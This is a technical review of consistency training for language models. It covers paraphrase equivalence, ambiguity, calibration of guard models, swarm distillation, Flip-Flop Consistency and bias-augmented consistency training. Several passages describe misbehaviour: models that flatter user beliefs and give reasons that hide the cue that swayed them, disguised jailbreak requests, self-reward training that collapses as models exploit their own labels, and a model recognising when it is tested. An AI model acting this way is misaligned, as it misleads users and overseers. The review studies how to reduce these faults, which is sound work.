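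Human checks work best when annotators are asked about the task. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied rewordings of instructions for models that grade texts. A standard program for comparing sentences gave the prompt pairs an average similarity of 0.93. The annotators instead judged whether the two prompts required the same evaluation task, which is close to the definition above. Their agreement with one another, which is separate from how many pairs they approved, was 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

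### The argument for training on relations between prompts

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) make the general case for consistency training in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*. Ordinary training scores each response separately, which they argue hides a class of faults. In their example, two users ask about the flavour enhancer MSG. One suggests that it is safe and the other that it is harmful, and the model agrees with both. Each reply seems acceptable until it is compared with the other.

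They express consistency as an if-then rule. Let $R(x_1,x_2)$ be true when two prompts have some chosen relation, and $S(y_1,y_2)$ when the two responses have a matching one. Then

$$\phi = \mathbb{1}\left[R(x_1,x_2) \rightarrow S(y_1,y_2)\right] - 1$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The score is 0 when the rule holds and −1 when it fails. If $R$ is false, the rule holds automatically and puts no pressure on the model, so choosing $R$ amounts to choosing which prompts the training will treat as related.

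The rule is an invariance when $S$ requires equal responses, and an equivariance when $S$ requires the response to change in a prescribed way. For example, a model that learns a new fact should start rejecting statements that contradict it. Equivariance covers some of the hard cases. "Is Canberra the capital?" and "Is it false that Canberra is the capital?" are not equivalent, but training can use the fact that their correct answers are always opposite. Likewise, a request for JSON should change the answer's layout but not its content.

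One objection is that this approach only moves the difficulty from writing good responses to choosing good relations. Pres and colleagues reply that checking whether two responses are consistent is easier than writing a consistent one, and that language models can do the checking at scale. This reply is more convincing for $S$ than for $R$. It is easy to see that "Canberra" and "Sydney" disagree, but the automatic checks above are sometimes wrong about whether two prompts deserve the same answer, and each mistake becomes a training example.

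Another objection is that a model can satisfy the rule in useless ways, for instance by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They propose combining $\phi$ with an ordinary objective that rewards helpful and specific responses, or limiting how far the model can move from its starting point. They concede that consistency might make a model too rigid where context should matter, and they consider the extent of this problem an open empirical question. In high-stakes uses, they would accept some loss of accuracy for a model that people can audit.

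Pres and colleagues also note that researchers have often built symmetries into neural network architectures, only for larger and more general models to outperform them. Their own proposal constrains only behaviour, not architecture. A more speculative worry is that strong pressure to be consistent everywhere could lead a model to form a stable representation of itself, which might help it recognise when it is being tested. On balance, they think consistent models will be easier to oversee, but they still want tests for deception.

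Equivalence is harder to define when a user's background is sometimes relevant. For a query $q$ from users with backgrounds $b$ and $b'$, Pres and colleagues want $P(\cdot \mid b,q) \approx P(\cdot \mid b',q)$, but only where background is irrelevant to the task. They propose another rule for groups with different values. Users in the same group should get similar answers to the same question, and where two groups' principles conflict, the model shouldn't impose one group's values on the other. The user has to state or confirm which group they belong to, and the model should not infer it from protected attributes such as race.

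The formula doesn't specify who decides when background is relevant. In the example of the nurse who asks about drug doses, a model that ignores the stated profession denies real nurses the detail they need, while a model that uses it gives the same detail to anyone who claims to be a nurse. The prompts with and without the profession are equivalent only under the first policy. A developer has to choose between the policies, because measuring how similar the prompts are can't settle which one is right.

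### When a question has two readings

A model's answers to different phrasings can also differ because the original question is ambiguous. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "When did the series The Office end?" The American series ended in 2013 and the British one in 2003. A model given five phrasings of this question could answer 2013 to three of them and 2003 to the other two.

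Averaging the five answers gives a single training target of 0.6 for 2013 and 0.4 for 2003, while taking the majority gives 1 and 0. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the target, so training on the average stops changing the model once it gives 2013 a probability of 0.6. With the majority label, the loss at that point is still $-\log 0.6 = 0.51$, and it keeps falling until the probability reaches 1.

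If 60% of the people who ask this question mean the American series, the first model's confidence of 0.6 is correct. The second model is certain, but wrong for the other 40%. Training on pseudo-labels, which are labels taken from a model's own majority answer, risks producing this false certainty whenever a set contains ambiguous questions.

Averaging is better but doesn't solve the problem. A model that answers 2013 six times in ten and 2003 the rest of the time still doesn't tell users which date applies to the series they mean. The best response is to ask which series the user means, or to give both dates. "When did the American version of The Office end?" is therefore not a valid variant of the original, because its correct response is different. If a paraphrasing model adds "American", it removes the ambiguity, and the checks on meaning should reject the result.

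Observed agreement doesn't show what caused the 3-to-2 split. It is $(3 \times 2 + 2 \times 1)/(5 \times 4) = 0.4$ whether the question has two readings, the model hasn't learned the answer, or the model has learned it but some wordings lead to a wrong answer. Consistency training is the right remedy only in the last case.

### Measuring doubt by varying the prompt

Researchers have tried to separate these causes. Nahum and colleagues describe input clarification ensembling, a method by Hou and colleagues that has a model write several clarified versions of a question and answer each one. Let $p_c$ be the distribution of answers to clarification $c$, and let $H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$ be its entropy, which is 0 when the model is certain and grows with doubt. The part of the doubt that comes from ambiguity is

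$$U = H\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_c p_c\Big) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_c H(p_c)$$

Suppose there are two clarifications, one for each series. A model that has learned both dates answers 2013 under one and 2003 under the other, each with certainty. The averaged distribution is split evenly between the two years and has entropy 0.69, while each separate distribution has entropy 0, so $U$ is 0.69. A model that has learned neither date might split evenly between the two years under both clarifications. The averaged distribution and each separate distribution then all have entropy 0.69, so $U$ is 0.

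For two variants, $U$ equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which some consistency methods use as a loss. Training with that loss on two clarified questions as if they were paraphrases would directly reduce $U$, the quantity used to detect the ambiguity.

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, split uncertainty in a similar way but use paraphrases instead of clarifications. They divide the variation in a model's answers into variation within each phrasing and variation between phrasings. They interpret the variation between phrasings as the model's sensitivity to wording, whereas Hou and colleagues interpret the corresponding part as ambiguity in the question. Both interpretations are reasonable, because Cox, Xu and colleagues assume that the variants share a meaning, while Hou and colleagues assume that their meanings differ. If a set contains both kinds of variant, the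 variation between them has no clear interpretation.

Variation in a model's answers across paraphrases helps predict its errors. Cox and colleagues drew six answers per question from GPT-3.5 and tested how well the spread of the answers separated correct responses from incorrect ones, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect separation scores 100. On TriviaQA, the score was 79.0 when all six answers came from one phrasing and 84.9 when each came from a different phrasing. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the score rose from 66.8 to 69.6. Accuracy did not fall. They also varied the sampling temperature, an idea from SPUQ, an earlier method by Gao and colleagues that estimates uncertainty by perturbing the input. This improved the score but lowered accuracy.

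The gain was larger for the chat model than for the base model. With twelve answers on TriviaQA, spreading them over six phrasings raised Llama 2-Chat's score from 79.2 to 83.6, but the base model's only from 87.5 to 88.1. Cox and colleagues take this as evidence that later training can tie a model's answers more closely to particular wordings. The models are old and come from only one family.

Disagreement between answers is less useful for detecting ambiguity because, as Nahum and colleagues point out, answers can mislead in both directions. Two readings of a prompt may produce the same answer, either because the model falls back on the same guess or because the correct answers coincide. For example, the tallest building in the world may be the same whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. Conversely, two clarifications with the same meaning may produce different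 answers because the model is sensitive to wording.

Their alternative uses clarifications instead of answers. A model writes clarifications of an input, groups those that mean the same thing and calculates the entropy over the groups. They tested this on three sets of ambiguous and clear inputs, including AmbigQA, which pairs questions with the answers to their different readings. On the same scale from 50 to 100, the new method averaged 63.3 and the best answer-based method averaged 60.9. The new method also needed between 4 and 26 times fewer output tokens. Neither method is reliable enough to be the only basis for leaving questions out of a training set.

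A model may also fail to show any doubt about an ambiguous question. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) built 539 sets of three matched questions: one with a single answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one that is impossible to answer without more information. It applied sixteen measures of uncertainty to five models, including GPT-4.1. Having several acceptable answers raised the uncertainty scores, as expected, but ambiguity lowered them, which means the models tended to commit to one reading. Agreement across phrasings is therefore poor evidence that a question is clear. A separate signal of ambiguity would help, and *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that knowing whether a question is ambiguous makes it easier to predict errors from uncertainty scores.

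### Calibration after consistency training

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Consistency training might improve calibration by removing random variation unrelated to the question, or harm it by removing warranted uncertainty.

Pinneri and Louizos measured the effect on their guard models. They moved each paraphrase's safety score toward a shared target, which they set in three ways: the mean of the scores, the median, and a "skew-aware" target that shifts up or down depending on which side the outliers are on. They report the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

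| Model | Before training | Mean target | Median target | Skew-aware target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 0.256 | 0.229 | 0.249 | 0.183 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.047 | 0.137 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.087 | 0.101 | 0.103 | 0.127 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.483 | 0.464 | 0.489 | 0.444 |
| Average of all six models | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.287 | 0.242 |

The skew-aware target improved calibration in the four models that were badly calibrated before training and worsened it in the two that were well calibrated. Pinneri and Louizos write that training maintained Granite Guardian's calibration, but its calibration error rose by almost half in the larger version and nearly doubled in the smaller one. The mean target made no difference on average, and the median target made calibration slightly worse. Agreement between paraphrases therefore doesn't produce good calibration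 by itself, and calibration depends heavily on the choice of target.

Temperature scaling, a much simpler method, did about as well as consistency training on LLaMA Guard 8B. It divides a model's log-odds by one constant, chosen using labelled examples. Temperature scaling alone reduced the error to 0.174, and using both methods reduced it to 0.118. But consistency training needs no labels, and it also raised this model's accuracy, which temperature scaling can't do.

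These results come from models that score a response as safe or unsafe, with one correct label for each item, so they don't settle what happens with a question like the one about The Office. The arithmetic of the two targets suggests that training on averages could remove the differences between phrasings while preserving the model's uncertainty within each one. Training on majority labels would remove both, so asking the question in six ways would no longer reveal the model's earlier uncertainty.

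## Training the answers to different phrasings to agree

When a developer has several phrasings of each question and no reason to trust one over the others, the training target has to come either from correct answers that people supply or from the model's own answers to the other phrasings. The methods in this section compare only the model's outputs and differ mainly in where they get that target.

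### From film reviews to prompt templates

The idea comes from semi-supervised learning, which trains a classifier on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, altered each unlabelled example in a way that should preserve its label, for instance by translating a film review into French and back. With $x$ a labelled example, $y$ its label, $u$ an unlabelled example and $\hat u$ its altered copy, the loss is

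$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) + \lambda\, \mathrm{CE}\big(p_{\tilde\theta}(\cdot \mid u),\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid \hat u)\big)$$

where CE is cross-entropy and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The tilde marks a copy of the model that stays fixed during the training step, so the prediction for the altered text moves toward the prediction for the original and not the other way round. With 20 labelled reviews, the method reached an error rate of 4.2%, lower than the best earlier model trained on 25,000.

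Their explanation of why this works also shows what can go wrong without labels. If two texts are linked whenever one is an altered version of the other, training for agreement spreads a label along the links, so every connected group needs at least one labelled example. In a group with none, the model can satisfy the loss by giving every text the same answer, whether or not it is correct.

*Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2022) uses no labelled examples. Its method picks two templates for the same item and uses the model's answer probabilities under one as the target for the other. The method is called swarm distillation because training on another predictor's outputs is known as distillation, and here each template is teacher and student in turn.

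A model can reach perfect agreement under this loss by giving every item the same label. To avoid that, Zhou and colleagues trained only very small LoRA adapters and kept the version of the model from just before Fleiss' kappa began a steady decline. Kappa corrects observed agreement $P$ for the agreement $P_e$ that templates would reach by drawing labels at random with the same overall frequencies:

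$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

If a model answers "yes" 95% of the time regardless of the item, $P_e$ is $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$. Observed agreement is then also about 0.905, so kappa is about 0 despite the high agreement.

They tested the method on T0-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on many tasks written as prompts. Accuracy, measured by averaging the predictions of all templates, rose on 9 of 11 datasets. The largest gain was 10.6 points on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy fell by 10.9 points on WSC, a test of what a pronoun refers to, because the version of the model selected using kappa was a bad one.

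Agreement accounted for only part of the gains. In a control, each template learned from its own predictions instead of another template's. This produced 4.7 of the 6.4 points gained on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, but almost no gain on RTE. On two of the three parts of ANLI, a harder test of the same kind as RTE, accuracy rose while kappa fell.

### The cost of averaging

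Hejabi and colleagues prove that swarm distillation pulls every phrasing toward the average of all of them. Let $q_1,\dots,q_K$ be the answer distributions that serve as targets, $\bar q$ their average and $p_j$ the distribution under template $j$, which training adjusts. Then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(q_i \,\|\, p_j) = \mathrm{KL}(\bar q \,\|\, p_j) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(q_i \,\|\, \bar q)$$

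The last sum doesn't contain $p_j$, so training affects only the distance to the average. If one template gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.30, the loss lowers the first probability as well as raising the second.

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* that agreement can rise while performance falls. They applied swarm distillation to Llama-2-chat models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and scored them on user requests with eleven phrasings each. The standard deviation across phrasings fell by 0.6, 2.0 and 0.8 points, but the average score also fell, by 0.2, 1.9 and 2.7 points.

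Hejabi and colleagues attribute this loss to averaging, but another experiment by Cao and colleagues suggests that averaging isn't the whole explanation. They averaged the models' probabilities over all phrasings while generating the answer, with no training. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 22.4 this way, against 19.5 for its average phrasing, and the 70-billion model scored 31.4 against 29.2. The 13-billion model did worse, with 17.3 against 24.0. Yet training toward such averages slightly lowered the scores of the two models that improved here. Cao and colleagues suspect that the models overfitted to their own outputs, which are noisier than the data they originally learned from.

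### Adding the correct answers

When labels are available, they can hold the answers in place while another term makes the phrasings agree. Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, did this for voice assistants. Given "wake me up at five am this week", the model has to name the intent (setting an alarm) and fill the slots (the time and date). They altered such requests with synonyms, paraphrases and words that sound alike, and trained with

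$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{altered}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{JS}}$$

The first two terms of the loss are cross-entropy with the correct output, one for the original request and one for the altered request. The third is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two output distributions, computed token by token. Paraphrasing a request can change the length of the output, so for paraphrases the method first averages each output's distributions over all its tokens. Averaging removes information about word order, so two outputs with the same tokens in a different order can have the same average.

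Qiang and colleagues report how much of the performance lost to the alterations each version of the loss recovered. Averaged over the three kinds of alteration, the results for LLaMA-7B on the MASSIVE dataset were:

| Terms in the loss | Intent | Slots |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels and divergence | 9% | 15% |
| Clean and altered labels | 46% | 49% |
| All three | 59% | 69% |

Labels on the altered requests accounted for most of the recovery. The divergence term recovered little without these labels but added 13 and 20 percentage points with them. Adding about 50,000 labeled altered requests without the divergence term recovered 58% and 59%, so the term partly substitutes for a larger training set.

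A later comparison is less favourable to Qiang and colleagues' method. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets with several templates each, then tested them on other tasks. Ordinary training on the varied templates mostly matched or beat the method. On held-out items from the training tasks, ordinary training also reduced the divergence between templates to between a half and a fifth of its level under single-template training, which left little for an explicit penalty to reduce. No method came close to eliminating sensitivity to the template, and the gap between the best and worst template remained at 40% to 57% of performance. Sadrieh and Štefánik tuned the weight of the divergence term only on the two smaller models, so better tuning might help somewhat.

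In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2024) rely even more on correct answers. They first fine-tune a model on paraphrases of each instruction, all paired with the same response. The model then answers each paraphrase and grades its own answers: 0 for the wrong type of answer, 1 for the right type with wrong content, and 2 for a correct answer. A ranking loss makes the answers graded 2 more probable than the others.

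The grading prompt includes the correct answer, and the ranking loss compares the probabilities of better and worse responses. No term rewards responses for resembling one another, so agreement is a by-product of more correct answers. GPT-4 judged 64.9% of response pairs from the original Vicuna-7B consistent. That share rose to 70.9% after ordinary fine-tuning, 77.5% after fine-tuning on paraphrased instructions and 83.0% after the ranking stage.

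### Flip-Flop Consistency

Hejabi and colleagues return to training without labels but replace the average with a majority vote. Their method, Flip-Flop Consistency, assumes that when most phrasings lead to the same answer, that answer is more likely to be right, while wrong answers tend to scatter. It processes each item as follows:

1. For each template $v$ and possible label $c$, compute the score $\mathrm{LL}[v,c]$, the average log probability per token of that label's text. The template votes for the label with the highest score.
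2. If no label has more than half of the $V$ votes, skip the item. Otherwise the winner $c^*$ becomes its pseudo-label.
3. For each template that voted for $c^*$, compute a confidence margin, $m_v = \mathrm{LL}[v,c^*] - \max_{c \neq c^*} \mathrm{LL}[v,c]$.
4. If the vote is unanimous and the median margin reaches a set threshold, treat all templates as confident. Otherwise, put up to $k$ of the majority voters with the largest margins in the confident group $T$ and all other templates in a second group $S$. At least one template must go into $S$.

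The loss depends on the outcome:

| Outcome of the vote | Loss |
|---|---|
| No strict majority | None |
| Unanimous and confident | Majority-label loss, plus Jensen–Shannon divergence among all templates |
| Any other majority | Majority-label loss, plus Jensen–Shannon divergence within $T$, plus KL divergence from each template in $S$ to the average of $T$ |

The majority-label loss, which Hejabi and colleagues call consensus cross-entropy, is $-\log p(c^*)$ averaged over all templates. Three weights balance the terms: $\lambda$ for the majority-label loss, $\beta$ for the Jensen–Shannon term and $w$ for the KL term. The method recalculates $w$ for each item:

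$$w = f_{\min} + (f_{\max} - f_{\min})\,\sigma(\Delta / t)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average score of $c^*$ in $T$ minus its average score in $S$, $t$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The pull on $S$ is therefore stronger when the two averages are further apart.

### One item, five templates

Suppose the question about Australia's capital offers two options, Canberra and Sydney, each a single token, and the model gives no probability to anything else. The five templates produce these invented probabilities:

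| Template | Canberra | Sydney | Vote | Margin | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Canberra | 2.94 | Confident |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Canberra | 2.20 | Confident |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Canberra | 1.39 | Confident |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Canberra | 0.41 | Other |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Sydney | – | Other |

Canberra has four of the five votes, a strict majority. With the settings that Hejabi and colleagues used for RTE, the confident group has at most three members, so template 4 goes in the other group with template 5, even though its answer is also Canberra.

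The majority-label loss, the average of $-\log p$ over the five templates, is 0.42, or 0.17 after weighting by $\lambda = 0.4$. The confident group already agrees closely, so its Jensen–Shannon divergence is only 0.019, or 0.007 after weighting by $\beta = 0.35$. The group's average probability for Canberra is 0.88. The KL divergence from that average is 0.26 for template 4 and 0.93 for template 5, with a mean of 0.60. The weight $w$ comes to 0.22, so this term contributes 0.13. The total loss is 0.31, nearly all of it from the majority-label loss and the KL term for templates 4 and 5.

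Swarm distillation would pull all five templates toward their overall average, 0.71, making the three best ones less certain. Flip-Flop Consistency pulls the weak templates toward 0.88, while the majority-label loss pushes every template toward 1.

If all five templates gave Canberra 0.90, the median margin would be 2.20, above the RTE threshold of 1.4, so the vote would count as unanimous and confident. The divergence among identical distributions is zero, so only the majority-label loss would have any effect. With a third option, Melbourne, the votes could split 2–2–1, in which case the method would skip the item.

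Swapping the two columns of probabilities in the table would leave every number in the calculation the same, and the model would learn to answer Sydney.

The paper calls the divergence terms a "representation alignment loss", but they compare probabilities over the vocabulary at the answer tokens, not hidden states. Hejabi and colleagues did measure hidden states after training. When templates use different words for the same label, such as "Yes" and "True", the divergence terms as written penalise the difference in wording even if both templates give the same answer.

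### What the majority vote achieved

Hejabi and colleagues tested the method on the same eleven classification datasets as Zhou and colleagues, with 4 to 15 templates each. They fine-tuned two models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using LoRA. Average changes for Qwen, in points, were:

| Training | Agreement | Mean F1 | Standard deviation of F1 across templates |
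|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm distillation | −0.38 | +1.40 | −0.47 |
| Majority-label loss alone | +11.68 | +8.36 | −3.05 |
| Flip-Flop Consistency | +11.62 | +8.94 | −3.29 |

The majority-label loss alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Together, the confidence margins, the two groups and the divergence terms raised F1 by 0.6 points and did not improve agreement. A developer could leave them out, along with the six settings that control them, and still get most of the benefit.

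Here, swarm distillation slightly raised F1 and slightly lowered agreement, the reverse of what Cao and colleagues found. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures of consistency, so the method's effect probably depends on the setting.

Llama improved by similar amounts, with agreement up 14.21 points, mean F1 up 7.98 and the standard deviation down 2.98.

The loss doesn't use labels, but these results did depend on some. Hejabi and colleagues used F1 on labelled validation data to choose which version of each model to keep, and they picked the settings separately for each dataset. A developer with no labels might do worse, as Zhou and colleagues' failure on WSC suggests.

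### When the majority is wrong

Voting helps when errors are independent and each template is right more than half the time. If five templates were each right 70% of the time on a two-way choice and erred independently, the majority would be right 84% of the time. If each were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right 32% of the time. But the same model answers every template, so the answers share its biases and voting corrects fewer errors than this calculation suggests.

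The results for seven of the datasets show how much the quality of the vote varies. The second column gives the F1 score of the original Qwen model's majority labels on validation data, and the others give test results before and after training with Flip-Flop Consistency.

| Dataset | F1 of majority labels | Mean F1 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (cause and effect) | 92.8 | 81.7 → 90.8 | 81.5 → 90.7 |
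| StoryCloze (story endings) | 89.2 | 85.4 → 96.3 | 85.2 → 97.3 |
| ANLI R1 (inference) | 66.9 | 39.2 → 58.4 | 52.3 → 78.9 |
| HellaSwag (continuations) | 37.8 | 35.4 → 70.3 | 50.9 → 77.0 |
| WSC (pronouns) | 38.7 | 42.4 → 41.7 | 74.3 → 75.2 |
| CB (inference) | 35.8 | 31.7 → 31.8 | 46.7 → 50.3 |
| WiC (word senses) | 1.2 | 11.5 → 10.0 | 85.0 → 87.0 |

On WSC, CB and WiC, agreement rose a little but F1 did not improve. The clearest case is WiC, where 99.6% of validation items had a strict majority but the majority labels had an F1 of 1.2. A model that always answers "no" has an F1 of 0 but is still right about half the time on a balanced test, so the low F1 doesn't mean that nearly all the labels were wrong. But training on labels that are almost all "no" only teaches the model to keep answering "no". Skipping items without a majority doesn't prevent this, because nearly every item has one.

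Swarm distillation had a higher F1 than Flip-Flop Consistency on all three of these datasets. This is expected when the majority is unreliable, because averaging keeps some weight on the minority answers, while voting discards them. However, the evidence is weak because CB has only 56 test items and WSC has 95. Voting can also work on WSC, where Llama's F1 rose from 44.7 to 54.6 and its agreement from 52.3 to 88.8.

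HellaSwag doesn't fit the explanation that bad labels cause the failures. Its majority labels were about as poor as those of CB and WSC, and a third of its items had no majority, yet mean F1 doubled. Without HellaSwag, the average gain for Qwen would be 6.3 points instead of 8.9. Perhaps its wrong labels were spread over the four options and largely cancelled out, while on WiC nearly all the errors were in the same direction. Part of the gain may also have little to do with agreement, as in Zhou and colleagues' control on the same dataset.

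### Teaching a model to check a paraphrase

Choi used the RoParQ questions for both supervised training and testing. Each training example contains a question and a paraphrase. Choi instructed the model to restate the question, write a paraphrase that keeps the meaning, and check that the same option is still right before answering. The model therefore learns to check for agreement as part of its written reasoning, and the loss has no separate term for agreement.

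The table shows accuracy and inconsistency before and after fine-tuning. Inconsistency is Choi's standard deviation across wordings, again converted back from the logarithmic scale, so lower is better.

| Model and subject | Accuracy | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 78.1% → 79.8% | 0.220 → 0.162 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 73.8% → 68.5% | 0.264 → 0.201 |
| Mistral-7B, general knowledge | 69.7% → 73.5% | 0.158 → 0.138 |
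| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 34.4% → 40.5% | 0.151 → 0.163 |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 80.2% → 82.1% | 0.139 → 0.132 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 94.2% → 95.1% | 0.045 → 0.035 |

Consistency improved in five of the six cases. In the sixth, Mistral on mathematics, accuracy rose by 6 points while consistency got slightly worse. Llama became more consistent on mathematics but lost 5.3 points of accuracy, so some of its new agreement must be on wrong answers. Choi calls this a minor decline, but it is larger than any of the three gains in general knowledge.

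It is hard to tell how much the paraphrase check contributed, because Choi compared the fine-tuned models with the originals, not with models fine-tuned on the same questions without the check. Extra training on similar questions could explain some of the improvement, particularly for Qwen, because a model that gets nearly everything right has little room to be inconsistent.

### Agreement as a reward

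Flip-Flop Consistency needs a fixed list of labels, so it doesn't directly apply to open-ended answers. Reinforcement learning doesn't need such a list. The model generates whole answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) applies this to systems that look up documents before answering. Its method, Con-RAG, generates several answers to each paraphrase of a question, then rewards an answer for matching the correct answer and for resembling the answers to the other paraphrases. An unusually worded answer can therefore still earn a reward if it is consistent with the others, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would penalise it for departing from the reference text.

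Other methods train without known correct answers and base the reward on a majority vote among the model's own answers. The usual version, included as a baseline in *Co-rewarding* (2025), samples many answers to a single question and treats the most frequent one as correct. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), such training can improve a model at first and then collapse as the model learns to exploit the labels it generates. Co-rewarding tries to prevent this by also requiring agreement across related questions and by taking its targets from a slowly changing copy of the model. A wrong answer that is the most frequent under one wording might then not be the most frequent under another, but the model would still be rewarded for an error it makes under every wording.

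Sadrieh keeps the correct answers and applies the vote to the training updates instead. Training on each phrasing would raise or lower each weight in the model. On 57% of the weights, at least two phrasings gave changes in opposite directions, and plain averaging cancelled about a fifth of the total size of the changes. One of the thesis's two methods, Prompt-TIES, discards the smallest changes, finds the majority direction for each weight and averages only the changes in that direction. If five phrasings gave changes of 3, 2, 2, −1 and −1, and none was small enough to discard, the plain average would be 1.0 and the merged change 2.3. The other method, Prompt-DARE, drops changes at random instead of by size and scales up the rest to compensate. On fully fine-tuned models, the two methods nearly halved the variance across phrasings on individual examples with little loss of accuracy, while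 the other training methods in the comparison did not reliably reduce that variance.

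## Training a model to answer as if a misleading cue were absent

When one variant of a question is the reference prompt plus a misleading cue, the obvious training target is the model's response without the cue, so no vote or average is needed to choose it. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) fine-tunes a model to give that response even when the cue is present. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024) introduced the method to reduce several kinds of biased reasoning, including sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with whatever the user seems to believe.

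### How BCT works

The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model a reference prompt, such as "What is the capital of Australia? (A) Sydney (B) Canberra", and record its response.
2. Add a cue to the prompt, such as "I think it's A, but what's your view?"
3. Pair the cued prompt with the response from step 1.
4. Fine-tune the model on many such pairs, mixed with ordinary instructions and responses so that it keeps following other requests.

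In step 1 the model might write, "Parliament sits in Canberra, so the answer is B." Given the cued prompt, the same model might have found reasons to prefer A. Training makes the first text more probable after the cued prompt. Let $x$ be the reference prompt, $\tilde x$ the cued prompt, $\theta_0$ the model's weights before training and $y$ the recorded response, which has $T$ tokens. The loss is

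$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid \tilde x, y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. This is the usual cross-entropy loss for fine-tuning, and only the pairing is new.

Suppose the response is a single letter. Without the cue, the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to B and 0.1 to A. With the cue, B falls to 0.3 and A rises to 0.7. If step 1 samples at random, the recorded response is B nine times in ten, with a loss of $-\log 0.3 = 1.20$, and A one time in ten, with a loss of 0.36. The average loss is 1.12. The lowest possible average is 0.33, the entropy of the distribution without the cue, and a model reaches it only by assigning B a probability of 0.9 with the cue as well. The gap of 0.79 between these averages is the KL divergence between the model's original distributions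 without and with the cue.

When the responses are sampled, BCT therefore trains the model to recover its original uncertainty. If step 1 used deterministic decoding instead, every target would be B, and training would push the probability of B toward 1, as training on majority labels does in Flip-Flop Consistency.

BCT trains the model on its own reference responses without using the correct answers, so it depends on those responses being mostly good. GPT-3.5's accuracy on Chua and colleagues' training questions ranged from 59% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, to 91% on easy school science. Across all the questions, about one target in five was wrong.

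Wrong facts are tolerable if the aim is only to stop the user's opinion from changing the answer, but harmful responses are not. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind applied BCT to harmful requests disguised so that a model fails to refuse them. They warn that BCT could make a model consistently unsafe, so they kept only the cases where the model refused the direct request and complied with the disguised one.

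### Results on nine kinds of cue

Chua and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo reason step by step before answering, a method called chain of thought. A model that follows a cue tends to write plausible reasons for the suggested answer without mentioning the cue. The researchers read 1,040 responses that had followed a cue. No response mentioned the cue for seven of the nine kinds, and for the other two the share that did varied by model but was at most 14%.

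They trained on only one kind of cue, a user who suggests an answer, in 64 rewordings and at various places in the prompt. They then tested the model on that cue and eight others, using different sets of questions. Their control was the same model fine-tuned on its own reference responses without any cues. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the cue pointed to.

| Cue | No cue | GPT-3.5 | Control | BCT |
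|---|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 12.5% | 35.5% | 29.0% | 15.6% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 0% | 49.5% | 38.6% | 17.0% |
| A wrong answer already in the model's own turn | 12.5% | 45.7% | 44.0% | 37.0% |
| A wrongly labelled example | 12.5% | 48.0% | 40.0% | 22.8% |
| An argument for a wrong answer | 12.5% | 79.3% | 84.5% | 71.7% |
| A black square that marked the right answer in the examples | 12.5% | 64.2% | 46.7% | 33.7% |
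| The outcome of a bet, when the question is whether it was worth taking | 13.2% | 47.6% | 46.6% | 38.2% |
| An irrelevant fact about one option | 12.5% | 26.0% | 24.2% | 18.2% |
| The order of two texts to compare | 0% | 51.2% | 48.2% | 48.6% |

(The paper's appendix appears to swap the figures for the wrong argument and the irrelevant fact. The version here matches its main text.)

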